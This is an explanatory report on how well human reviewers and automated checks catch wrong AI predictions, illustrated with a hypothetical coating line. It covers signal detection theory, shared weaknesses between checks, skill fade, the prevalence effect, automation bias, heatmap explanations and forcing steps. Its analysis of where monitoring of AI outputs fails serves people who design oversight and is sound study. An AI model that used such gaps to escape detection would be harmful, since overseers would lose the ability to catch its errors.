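The cumulative sum detects small shifts much faster and raises fewer false alarms. At 10,000 parts a day, it would still raise about 21 false alarms daily, so the plant would probably chart averages of many parts instead of single parts.

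Even with a faster alarm, the chart's main limitation is that it shows a shift in the predictions but not whether the model has become biased or the coating really is thicker. If the plant also uses the predictions to control the paint flow, the shift may not last. When the biased model predicts 53 micrometres, the controller reduces the flow until the predictions average 50 again. Every chart of the predictions then looks normal, but the parts leave with 47 micrometres of paint. The paint balance or a few measurements would reveal the problem.

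Rare moderate errors are even harder to detect. If wrong predictions have the same distribution as correct ones, any rule based on the value alone flags both at the same rate. Staff who examine the most extreme 10 percent of predictions will then find 10 percent of the errors, as they would with a random sample of the same size. Stricter limits and more experienced reviewers can't change this. Reviewers need additional information that would have been different if the prediction had been right.

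### Sensitivity and the reviewer's threshold

An expert reviewer may have new evidence, such as a pressure trace with a dip in it or a note that someone changed the nozzle, but this evidence is rarely conclusive. *Signal detection theory* describes how well a person or a machine can separate two kinds of case when the evidence is noisy. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube et al., 2026) applies the theory to people who oversee AI systems. It points out that overseers must have access to relevant cues in time and be able to notice them and tell them apart. For example, a maintenance log that arrives the morning after a decision cannot inform that decision.

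In the simplest version of the theory, the reviewer combines all the evidence about a prediction into one suspicion score. The scores of correct predictions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of wrong predictions have the same spread but a mean of $d'$ ("d prime"), which is the reviewer's *sensitivity*. The reviewer flags every prediction with a score above a *threshold* $c$. If $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$, the false-alarm rate is $F = 1-\Phi(c)$ and the detection rate is $D = \Phi(d'-c)$. It follows that $d' = z(D) - z(F)$, where $z$ is the inverse of $\Phi$.

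A false-alarm limit of 5 percent puts the threshold at 1.645. If $d'$ is also 1.645, the average wrong prediction has a score exactly at the threshold, and the reviewer detects half the errors. To detect 90 percent, the average wrong prediction must score 1.282 above the threshold, which takes a $d'$ of about 2.93. The table gives the detection rate for several sensitivities and false-alarm limits:

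| Sensitivity $d'$ | 1 percent false alarms | 5 percent false alarms | 20 percent false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 percent | 5 percent | 20 percent |
| 1 | 9 percent | 26 percent | 56 percent |
| 1.645 | 25 percent | 50 percent | 79 percent |
| 2.17 | 44 percent | 70 percent | 91 percent |
| 2.93 | 73 percent | 90 percent | 98 percent |

Moving along a row requires only a change of threshold, while moving down a column requires better evidence or more skill in reading it. If a plant tells its reviewers to be more careful, they may simply lower their threshold, catching more errors but also raising more false alarms. A detection rate therefore means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate.

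In the same scheme, the biased model's shift of one standard deviation corresponds to a $d'$ of 1. The upper limit is a threshold of 3, which gives the detection rate of 2.3 percent. Lowering the threshold to 1.645 would raise detection to 26 percent but would also flag 5 percent of healthy predictions.

The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much each kind of mistake costs. If $p$ is the error rate and a missed error costs $r$ times as much as a false alarm, the cheapest threshold is

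$c = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-p}{p\,r}$

On the coating line, $p$ is 0.5 percent. A reviewer with a $d'$ of 2.17 who wants to minimize total mistakes has $r=1$ and should use a threshold of about 3.5. This reviewer would catch four of the day's 50 errors and raise about two false alarms. If a missed error costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1.4, and the reviewer catches 78 percent of errors but also flags 8 percent of correct predictions. Reviewers who pass almost every prediction may therefore be attentive but trying mainly to minimize total mistakes.

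### The workload of reviewing everything

If staff had time to review the prediction for every part on the coating line, and they caught 70 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the correct predictions, they would raise about 530 flags a day. About 35 would be real errors and 498 would be false alarms, while 15 errors would be missed. Technicians can measure 50 parts a day, so they would need more than ten days to measure the parts flagged in one day. If they measured 50 of the flagged parts at random, they would find about three errors.

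Letting software make the first selection is more practical. The automatic plausibility check flags 239 parts, of which 40 are errors. An expert could review those 239 parts in two hours. With the same 70 percent detection and 5 percent false alarms, the expert would pass on 28 errors and about ten false alarms for measurement, which is within the technicians' daily limit of 50 measurements. However, 22 errors would escape instead of 15. The calculation assumes that the expert has evidence the software didn't use. If both look only at the predicted value, all 239 parts will seem suspicious to the expert too, and the review will remove few false alarms.

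A more accurate model does little to reduce the review work. If the error rate fell from 0.5 to 0.05 percent, staff reviewing every part would still raise about 500 flags a day, but only three or four would be real errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a single-author theoretical paper, argues that if AI triples the number of applications to a review agency and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. That arithmetic is correct, but a plant whose output stays the same would still have fewer errors with a better model. The paper also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who found that supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate, and adds that even motivated supervisors can review only a limited amount.

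### When two checks share a weakness

Two checks that each miss 10 percent of errors will together miss only 1 percent if they are *independent*, meaning that an error missed by one check is no more likely than any other error to get past the other check. In general, the joint miss rate is the first check's miss rate multiplied by the second check's miss rate among the errors the first missed. If both checks rely on the same sensor or the same assumption, the second may miss all of those errors, in which case the joint miss rate is still 10 percent.

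Partial overlap is probably more common, and even a small shared weakness can account for most of the errors that both checks miss. Suppose each check misses 10 percent of all errors, and neither can find those caused by a faulty pressure sensor, which make up 5 percent of the total. Each check then misses about 5.3 percent of the remaining errors. Even if the checks are independent on those, together they miss about 5.3 percent of all errors, compared with 1 percent if they were fully independent.

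On the coating line, the model might predict thickness from the spray pressure, while a plausibility formula calculates it from pressure and spraying time. If the pressure sensor reads too high, the model and the formula will agree on the wrong thickness, and an engineer who examines the pressure trace will find it consistent with both. The paint balance uses the scales under the tank, so it protects better against this sensor error even if it is less precise.

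Two of the oil field's three estimates per well also share an input. According to Sjulstad and colleagues, the physical meters and the simulations both depend on data about the fluid's properties. An outdated value could push both estimates in the same direction and make a correct machine-learning estimate look wrong. The usual calculation treats measurement errors as independent, so it would count the shared mistake as two separate pieces of evidence. Human reviewers can also share errors with a model. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer and a second model that rely on the same incorrect reference material.

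The value of a second source can also be measured by how much it raises sensitivity ($d'$). Two sources that each have a $d'$ of 1.645 and independent noise have a combined $d'$ of $\sqrt{1.645^2+1.645^2} = 2.33$. At 5 percent false alarms, adding the second source raises detection from 50 to 75 percent. Detection reaches only 60 percent if the noise has a correlation of 0.5, and it stays at 50 percent if the sources are copies of each other.

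### A better checker and less practised people

The calculations so far treat the reviewer's sensitivity as fixed. Gan and Gan model how it might change when software takes over most of the checking. Their model adds up three independent sources of evidence, $d'^2 = B + K + G$, where $B$ is what people can detect without special training, $K$ is what trained skill adds, and $G$ is what the automated checker adds. When the checker fails, $G$ drops to zero.

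In their worked illustration, skill fades by 15 percent per period unless the organisation pays for practice or training. The organisation knows this, bears the full cost of missed errors, and spends the amount that minimises its expected total cost. The checker is out of service 20 percent of the time in the long run, usually for several periods in a row. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, three organisations that differ only in their checker get these detection rates:

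| Automated checker | While it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 86.8 percent | 75.0 percent | 77.8 percent |
| Middle | 91.1 percent | 50.0 percent | 74.6 percent |
| Strongest | 99.3 percent | 21.5 percent | 71.5 percent |

In the model, the organisation with the strongest checker gives its people no routine practice. The checker already catches nearly every error while the software works, so extra human skill would prevent too few errors to justify the practice. When the software fails, people detect 21.5 percent of errors, not much more than the 12.6 percent that people without the special training would find. The organisation foresees this loss of skill and accepts it, so the loss is not a result of carelessness.

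These figures are illustrative, because Gan and Gan chose the parameters rather than estimating them from a workplace. They cite evidence that points the same way, including a study in which doctors found fewer growths in colonoscopies without AI after AI assistance had been introduced, but say that none of it isolates the mechanism. The model also assumes that people notice at once when the checker fails, that errors are as common during failures as at other times, and that people make full use of a working checker, which leaves out automation bias. The first two assumptions are doubtful in a factory, where a new paint could stop the checker from working properly without anyone noticing and also cause more wrong predictions.

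In the illustration, the organisation with the strongest checker does worse during failures, but over the long run it misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest. The illustration therefore doesn't support buying worse software. How much human skill a plant needs in reserve depends on whether it must keep shipping when its checker is down. If it can hold the parts until the software works again, it may need little.

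A plant that can't wait could accept more false alarms for a while. In the illustration, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent lifts detection at the start of the failure from 21.5 to 50.6 percent without any extra skill, but on the coating line that would mean almost 2,000 false alarms a day. Retraining people after the failure is too slow to help with the first decisions. If skill fades by 10 percent per period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, people must start with 37 percent more skill than the plant needs to avoid falling short in the meantime.

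### How many test cases it takes

A plant can estimate its reviewers' $d'$ by giving them new cases with known answers and recording both detections and false alarms. Real errors are often too rare for this, so Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors among verified cases. With 100 wrong cases and 100 correct ones, the standard error of $d'$ is about 0.25 when the true value is 1.645 and the false-alarm rate is 5 percent. The 95 percent interval for $d'$ is then roughly 1.15 to 2.14, which at that false-alarm rate corresponds to detecting 31 to 69 percent of errors. Raising the number of correct cases to 400 reduces the standard error to 0.16. By the same formula, a kit of 50 defects and 450 good units would give about 0.20.

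Tests of this size can distinguish a reviewer who detects half the errors from one who detects 90 percent. They can't reliably detect the skill lost in a single period of the illustration, so a plant that wants to track such losses needs more cases, longer intervals between tests, or combined results from several reviewers.

The plant can use the same cases to measure how far a reviewer and an automated checker overlap, by testing each alone and both together. Under the model, the squared sensitivity of the pair should equal the sum of their separate squared sensitivities. A reviewer with a $d'^2$ of 2.7 and a checker with 6.25 should reach about 9 together, enough to catch 91 percent of errors at 5 percent false alarms. If they reach only 7, they catch 84 percent. The shortfall may mean that both depend on the same information or that the reviewer defers to the checker, and the plant can't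 tell which from the total alone. A checker that reports only pass or fail also loses some evidence, because the reviewer can't tell a narrow pass from a clear one.

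## Experiments on how well people catch wrong outputs

The coating line reviewer who catches 70 percent of errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of correct predictions is hypothetical. Researchers measure how well real people do by giving them items whose true condition is known and counting their mistakes. Most of these experiments involve no AI and test how well people find faults in parts, medical images or laboratory results. In a smaller number, people receive advice from an AI that is sometimes wrong.

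### Inspectors looking at parts

Judi See, a human-factors specialist, surveyed inspection research from the 1950s onwards in Sandia National Laboratories' *Visual inspection* (2012). Her *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014) reports that error rates of 20 to 30 percent are common. Inspectors miss defects more often than they reject good parts, and some miss even the most obvious defects.

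How often people miss errors depends heavily on the task. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, gives a minimum error rate of about one in 1,000, mainly for very simple accept-or-reject decisions. It cites detection rates of around 50 percent for liquid penetrant testing, where a liquid makes surface cracks easier to see. Accuracy also varies widely between people. Ann Speed, one of the contributors, collected data from more than 1,000 airport security screeners, and no test of eyesight, reasoning or visual search explained more than 4 percent of the variation in their accuracy. A plant probably can't find good reviewers with a general aptitude test, so it has to test them on the task itself.

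*Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* reports an experiment with 82 inspectors who work on US nuclear weapons and 140 parts. See's 2014 plan for it required inspectors to have at least a year's experience and to train to 90 percent accuracy first. Each would then check 100 thin foil tabs for faults such as creases and tears, followed by 40 tabs that an earlier inspector had been less than fully confident about. The inspectors rejected 85 percent of the defective parts but also 35 percent of the good ones. Having a second person inspect the doubtful cases did not effectively improve overall accuracy.

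The detection rate is slightly above the industry average of 80 percent that See cites, but the false-alarm rate is unusually high. The two rates give a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 1.4. If the inspectors raised their threshold until they rejected only 5 percent of good parts, they would catch about 41 percent of the defects, provided the simple model with one suspicion score applies. The tabs belong to safety-critical components, which may have made the inspectors cautious.

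On the coating line, software flags 239 parts a day, 40 of them with wrong predictions. A reviewer with See's rates would send the technicians 34 of the wrong predictions and about 70 correct ones, twice as many parts as they can measure. These rates may be optimistic for this job, because the reviewer can't see the coating's thickness the way an inspector can see a crease.

### How often people reject the same vial

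If inspectors catch 70 percent of defects on average, each defect may have a 70 percent chance of being caught, or some may be obvious and others invisible. A second independent inspector would help only in the first case, but the average alone doesn't show which case applies.

A 1940 court case shows how uncertain a single inspection can be. The US Food and Drug Administration claimed that a company's injectable medicine contained visible particles. The experienced inspector who had reported the contamination could not tell the good ampoules from the contaminated ones on the witness stand, and the case failed. Knapp (1999), in *The Scientific Basis for Visible Particle Inspection*, cites the case to argue that each container has a probability of rejection, which people can estimate only by inspecting it repeatedly.

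The resulting *Knapp method* dates from 1980. A3P's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) explains it with illustrative data from a LEO Pharma factory. The company made a test kit in which 10 percent of the units contained a particle, such as glass, steel or a fibre. Five inspectors each went through the kit ten times, giving 50 verdicts per unit. The share of verdicts that reject a unit is its detection probability, $p_i$. Units below 30 percent belong to the accept zone, those from 30 to just under 70 percent to the grey zone, and those at 70 percent or more to the reject zone. For the $m$ units in the reject zone, the method calculates the *reject zone efficiency*:

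$RZE = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{p_i \ge 0.7} p_i$

An inspection machine then examines the same kit many times. It qualifies if its average detection rate on these $m$ units is at least as high as the human average.

This is a fair way to compare a machine with people, but a high score doesn't mean either finds most defects. The human score can't fall below 70 percent, because the calculation leaves out every unit that people reject less often than that. A machine could pass while missing all the defects in the other two zones. Chance also raises the human score a little. A unit that people would reject 65 percent of the time in the long run has more than a one-in-four chance of reaching 70 percent in 50 independent inspections.

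The number of inspections needed depends partly on how many units in the kit fall in the reject zone. In A3P's example, people and machine both have an efficiency of 88 percent, and the zone contains 80 units. According to statistical tables, each unit then needs at least 12 inspections, compared with 31 if the zone contains only 30 units. Staff at the factory also wanted fewer runs because they had to review the images. The product contains harmless bubbles, so they had to check whether the machine had rejected a unit because of the particle or a bubble. Otherwise, they could count a rejection caused by a bubble as a successful detection, even though the machine might not reject that unit again. The early tests produced about 4,000 image sequences.

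People are also more likely to catch larger faults. Narhi, Bou-Assaf and colleagues (2021), in *Filling the Pharmacopeial Gaps of Visual Inspection*, cite studies with artificial beads in which people found fewer than 5 percent of particles below 50 micrometres, about 70 percent of those between 50 and 100, and more than 95 percent of most particles above 200. Real particles can be harder to see, since clumps of protein bend light much as the surrounding liquid does. Large particles explain some very good results. In *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy*, three technicians found all the visible particles by eye, but the glass particles measured 224 or 600 micrometres.

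A plant could adapt the method by showing reviewers the same recorded predictions several times, hidden among others, and reporting results separately for errors of 6, 10 and 20 micrometres. This would reveal errors that no reviewer ever catches. The method would work less well for cases with a distinctive maintenance note or sensor trace, because reviewers would remember the answer.

### When errors are rare

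Tests usually contain many more faults than a production line does. This matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In a 2005 study, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search artificial images of baggage for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

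People who rarely find a target tend to demand stronger evidence before they report one. They also stop searching sooner. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, both detections and false alarms fall when targets are rare, and searchers look at fewer objects in each image. Demanding stronger evidence can be reasonable then, but searchers who look at less of the image miss evidence that was available.

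The best test with professionals comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so cancers still made up about 1 percent of the images. No radiologist reported noticing an inserted case. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer.

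| Setting | Share of images with cancer | Cancers detected | Healthy cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | about 1 percent | 70 percent | 20 percent |
| Laboratory session | 50 percent | 88 percent | 27 percent |

In normal work, the radiologists missed 15 cancers. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the missed cancers were visible to experts. The settings differed in more than prevalence, because the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher with apparently real patients, which would have led to fewer misses in normal work, the opposite of what they found.

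A higher threshold alone does not explain the figures well. If the radiologists' ability to tell abnormal cases from healthy ones had stayed the same, a fall in detection from 88 to 70 percent should have cut false alarms from 27 to about 10 percent, but they fell only to 20. The radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly during normal work. However, the false-alarm rates are based on only 50 healthy cases, which is too few to be sure, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

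*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that security screeners show the effect too, but it is not universal. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, radiologists and novices looked for lesions that appeared in 2 to 40 percent of images, and neither group missed a larger share of them when they were rarer, possibly because the task was fairly easy. In *Hip fracture or not*, specialists became more reluctant to report a fracture when fractures were rare, but doctors from other fields became more willing to.

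*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* found that experts and novices adjusted their thresholds for calling a blood cell abnormal to the prevalence of abnormal cells only when they were told whether their answers were right. Their sensitivity did not improve. Many plant reviewers never learn the true values for the parts they pass, so their thresholds may depend more on what they believe about the model than on how often it is wrong.

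People often miss more targets when targets are rare, but changing the question can remove this effect. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which the effect disappeared when people chose the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether a target was present. The effect returned when other researchers added a yes-or-no decision about the chosen item. A reviewer can therefore find the most suspicious case and still decide that it is probably fine. Mixing in known targets also helps, at least in a laboratory search for letters.

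On the coating line, 0.5 percent of predictions are wrong, so anyone reviewing a random sample works under conditions similar to those in the clinic. Among flagged parts, about 17 percent of predictions are wrong, which is another reason to let software select the parts an expert reviews. Test kits with 10 percent defects, such as LEO Pharma's, may overstate how many defects people catch on a normal day.

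Testing people with a realistic share of errors takes time. If an expert reviews 50 random parts a day and the factory wants to keep the share of errors at 1 percent, it can insert one wrong prediction every four days. Inserting 50 would take 200 working days.

Long periods of monitoring can lower detection further. See and colleagues cite a recommended limit of two hours for continuous visual inspection. They also warn that automation can worsen the problem by turning an active inspector into someone who watches a machine and makes occasional spot checks. These concerns apply most directly to an operator watching a live trend display. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that classic vigilance experiments use signals that appear briefly, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. An engineer with a list of flagged parts is in a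 similar position and can take a break without missing anything.

### Experts judging laboratory values

Medical laboratories provide a closer parallel to the review of predicted numbers. Before releasing a blood result, a specialist may judge whether it fits the patient's earlier values and other results, without repeating the test. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control* (Lorde, Mahapatra and Kalaria, 2024) reviews several experiments that compare specialists with software on this task.

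Strylewicz and Doctor took results from a diabetes trial with separate samples for glucose and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. They added errors to half of the samples from one visit, moving some HbA1c values up or down by 1 percentage point and some glucose values by 3.89 millimoles per litre. Laboratory experts and a *Bayesian network*, a model that calculates probabilities from the relationships between quantities, then looked for the errors.

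The researchers compared the network and the experts by the *area under the curve*, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong result gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The network scored 0.79 and the best expert scored 0.73. Under the simple model of suspicion scores, these correspond to $d'$ values of 1.14 and 0.87. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the network would detect about 31 percent of the errors and the best expert about 22 percent. Both would miss more than two thirds of the errors, which matters more to a plant than the difference between them.

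In another experiment, Doctor and Strylewicz planted errors in data from a diabetes prevention study and compared how well a Bayesian network and 11 experts detected them. The network did better than seven of the experts and no worse than the other four.

Farrell tested more people on a different error, *wrong blood in tube*, in which a sample carries another patient's name. He used patients with two sets of results for six substances within a week, and swapped the newer set between patients in half of the cases. Fifty laboratory professionals classified 77.8 percent of the cases correctly. Eight machine-learning models classified between 86.5 and 92.1 percent correctly.

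Real mislabelling is much rarer. Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025), in *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, give an estimate of about one in 1,000 samples, which they consider probably too low. If Farrell's professionals were equally accurate on swapped and genuine samples, and kept the same threshold for flagging samples at work, then in a batch of 10,000 with ten mislabelled, they would catch about eight but wrongly flag more than 2,200. Even the best model would wrongly flag nearly 800. In practice, people would raise their threshold to avoid so many false alarms, and would then miss more of the mislabelled samples.

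Time pressure may also reduce detection. Demirci and colleagues compared a neural network with specialists during routine work. A second review, without time pressure, found 127 invalid results that the specialists had accepted and the network had rejected.

The planted errors in these experiments were altered values and swapped samples, not AI mistakes. A swapped sample replaces a patient's whole set of values with another person's, so several numbers may conflict with the patient's history at once. A model trained to keep its average error small tends to predict something near the usual value when its inputs contain little useful information. Its mistakes may therefore look more ordinary than a swapped sample and be harder to detect for reviewers who see only the numbers. On the other hand, an engineer may have a maintenance log or sensor trace that provides better evidence for checking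 a prediction than six blood values provide for checking whose sample was tested.

### People checking an AI's output

Checking a machine's answer differs from inspecting a part because the reviewer has already seen a proposed answer. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on how people use automation, many of them in simulated cockpits and control rooms. It distinguishes *omission errors*, in which people overlook a problem because the automation did not report it, from *commission errors*, in which they follow wrong advice. On the coating line, an engineer makes an omission error by missing a visible fault in a part that the software passed, and a commission error by accepting a wrong thickness prediction despite a suspicious pressure trace.

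Parasuraman and Manzey explain both mainly by attention. People with several tasks give less attention to the one the automation seems to handle well, and they may look at contrary evidence without taking it in. The problem affects experts as well as beginners, and practice or instructions alone do not reliably prevent it. This explanation fits control rooms, where operators have other work to do, better than dedicated reviews with time set aside for each case.

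In radiology, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested commission errors directly in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct. Of the next 40, the researchers had made 12 wrong on purpose. The radiologists chose the correct category this often:

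| Experience | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80 percent | 20 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81 percent | 25 percent |
| Very experienced | 82 percent | 46 percent |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so their accuracy on those cases did not show how much they would differ when the suggestions were wrong. Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures are not quite detection rates, because a radiologist could reject the suggestion and still choose another wrong category. A plant reviewer only has to notice that a prediction looks doubtful and send the part for measurement. Also, 30 percent of the suggestions were wrong, whereas a plant's model may be right hundreds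 of times in a row, which gives people more reason to trust it.

A randomised trial from 2025 found a similar problem with a language model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. One group could consult correct recommendations for every case, while the other group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six. The average diagnostic score was about 85 percent with correct advice and 73 percent with the partly wrong advice. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, the wrong advice lowered scores on those cases by about 23 points.

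The trial shows that wrong advice does harm even when trained professionals are free to ignore it. It doesn't show how the doctors would have scored without advice, because both groups had recommendations from the model. The doctors also judged written cases and couldn't order tests. A plant that can measure a doubtful part has a safeguard the doctors lacked, but it only helps if the reviewer doubts the prediction.

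### Why a better team score doesn't show that people catch errors

Many studies of human oversight compare people who use an AI with people who work alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses the 370 resulting comparisons as Hedges' $g$, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

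People working with AI did better than people alone (average $g$ = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (average $g$ = −0.23). The losses occurred mainly in tasks that required a decision, as reviewing does. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

By contrast, See and colleagues cite an older inspection study by Hou, Lin and Drury (1993), which found that combinations of people, sensors and computers typically did better than any of them alone. This is compatible with the meta-analysis if people in the 1993 study could see defects that the machines of the time missed. Whether people still have such an advantage depends on the task and the evidence available, and the average from the meta-analysis can't show whether they have it at a particular plant.

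Comparing AI-assisted inspectors' accuracy with that of inspectors alone or the AI alone does not measure how many AI errors people catch. Suppose inspectors working alone judge 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and an AI judges 950 correctly. An inspector who accepts every AI verdict also gets 950 right, 150 more than without the AI, but catches none of its 50 errors. A second inspector corrects 20 of the errors (40 percent) but also overturns 40 correct verdicts, and so gets 930 right. The second inspector catches more errors but scores lower than the first, and both score well above inspectors working alone.

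The same calculation works for any accuracy. If the AI is right with probability $A$, and the reviewer has a detection rate $D$ and a false-alarm rate $F$, the accuracy of the team is

$A_T = A(1-F) + (1-A)D$

This assumes that the reviewer corrects every error they detect and turns every correct output they reject into a wrong one. The team is more accurate than the AI only if $F/D$ is less than $(1-A)/A$. If the AI has an error rate of 0.5 percent and the reviewer detects 70 percent of the errors, the reviewer's false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.35 percent. None of the inspectors, radiologists or laboratory experts in these experiments came close to that combination of detection and false-alarm rates.

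The condition is this strict only when the reviewer's judgement replaces the AI's output. If a plant instead measures every part the reviewer flags, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary measurement but does not make a correct value wrong. Even a reviewer with See's 35 percent false-alarm rate would then make the final values more accurate, as long as the technicians could keep up. But an engineer who corrects predicted values by judgement alone could easily introduce more errors than he or she removes.

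## Experiments on arrangements meant to improve review

Few reviewers have a false-alarm rate low enough to improve on an accurate AI by judgement alone. Employers can try to help reviewers by changing what they see, when they see it or which cases they receive. Researchers have tested several such changes, though seldom in a factory.

### Showing reviewers an explanation

An *explanation* is information added to a model's output to show which parts of the input led to it. For an image, it is often a *heatmap*, which colours the areas where the model found signs of a fault. A worker who sees colour over one component can inspect it and decide whether it is faulty.

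*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on heatmaps. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, all familiar with the products, inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI quality score from 0 to 100, and knew that the AI could make mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned workers to see the score alone or with a heatmap. In the second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays under the same two conditions.

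| | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5 percent | 98.6 percent | 72.4 percent | 82.1 percent |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4 percent | 96.9 percent | 57.7 percent | 50.8 percent |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0 percent | 93.0 percent | 90.4 percent | 90.4 percent |

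Judging by its accuracy figures, the factory's AI was wrong on only five of the 200 boards: it missed two defects and rejected three good boards. The heatmaps therefore helped workers catch about half an error more on average. They helped more when the AI was right, reducing the average number of correct outputs a worker overruled from about 13 to three. Workers who saw only a score judged about 187 boards correctly, fewer than the AI's 195, while those with heatmaps reached 197. Treating the averages as one person's results, sensitivity to the AI's errors ($d'$) rose from 2.6 to 4.1. The heatmaps didn't slow workers down, as both groups took about five seconds per image.

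This is the best evidence that a simple aid can help factory workers catch AI errors, but it rests on only five errors. The statistical tests account for differences between workers, but not for the chance that five other errors would have been harder to see. The researchers also excluded two workers who had approved every board, although this behaviour is what makes human oversight useless. They report that including these two workers did not change the conclusions.

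Among radiologists, the heatmaps raised agreement with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Overall performance improved because the AI was usually right, but the radiologists caught fewer of its errors. One likely reason the factory workers' results differed is that a worker can compare a suspicious component with the picture of a good board, whereas a radiologist looking at the highlighted area still has to decide whether a faint shadow is a lesion. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants that fit this account, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. Expertise seems to matter less. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with untrained people recruited online, heatmaps helped them almost as much as they had helped the workers.

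Other results are mixed. Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier medical experiment in which explanations raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, perhaps because participants also saw a deliberately biased AI and trusted it less. *Engaging with AI* (2025) warns that people may rely on visual aids without checking whether the AI is right. In its experiment, showing the AI's confidence worked better, since people relied on the AI more when it was correct and less when it was wrong. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles language models play in human decisions, cites a finding that explanations lead people to overestimate how accurate the models' answers are.

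Companies already want such displays for quality control. Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) worked with manufacturers and technology suppliers for two years. In *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, they proposed heatmaps, uncertainty displays and a timeline of past corrections, but they have not yet tested whether these help inspectors in practice.

A predicted number is harder to explain usefully than a prediction about an image. An explanation of a predicted film thickness might show that chamber pressure influenced the prediction most. That could help an engineer who knows the pressure sensor is faulty, but it gives no direct way to check whether the thickness is right. In plants, explanations of predicted numbers will probably produce results closer to the radiologists' than to the Siemens workers'.

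### Judging before seeing the prediction

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see. One remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Psychologists class this as a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes people think before accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the approach to medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose.

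Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some answered first and could then revise their answer, some waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. The paper combines the three groups:

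| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42 percent | 56 percent | 57 percent |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49 percent | 8 percent | 27 percent |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64 percent | 48 percent |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that the forcing steps lowered accuracy by about five percentage points on questions where the AI was right. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a simple pause. Participants also rated the systems with forcing steps as more complex. People who enjoy mental effort gained the most from the steps,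 but they liked and trusted the systems with forcing steps less than the systems without them.

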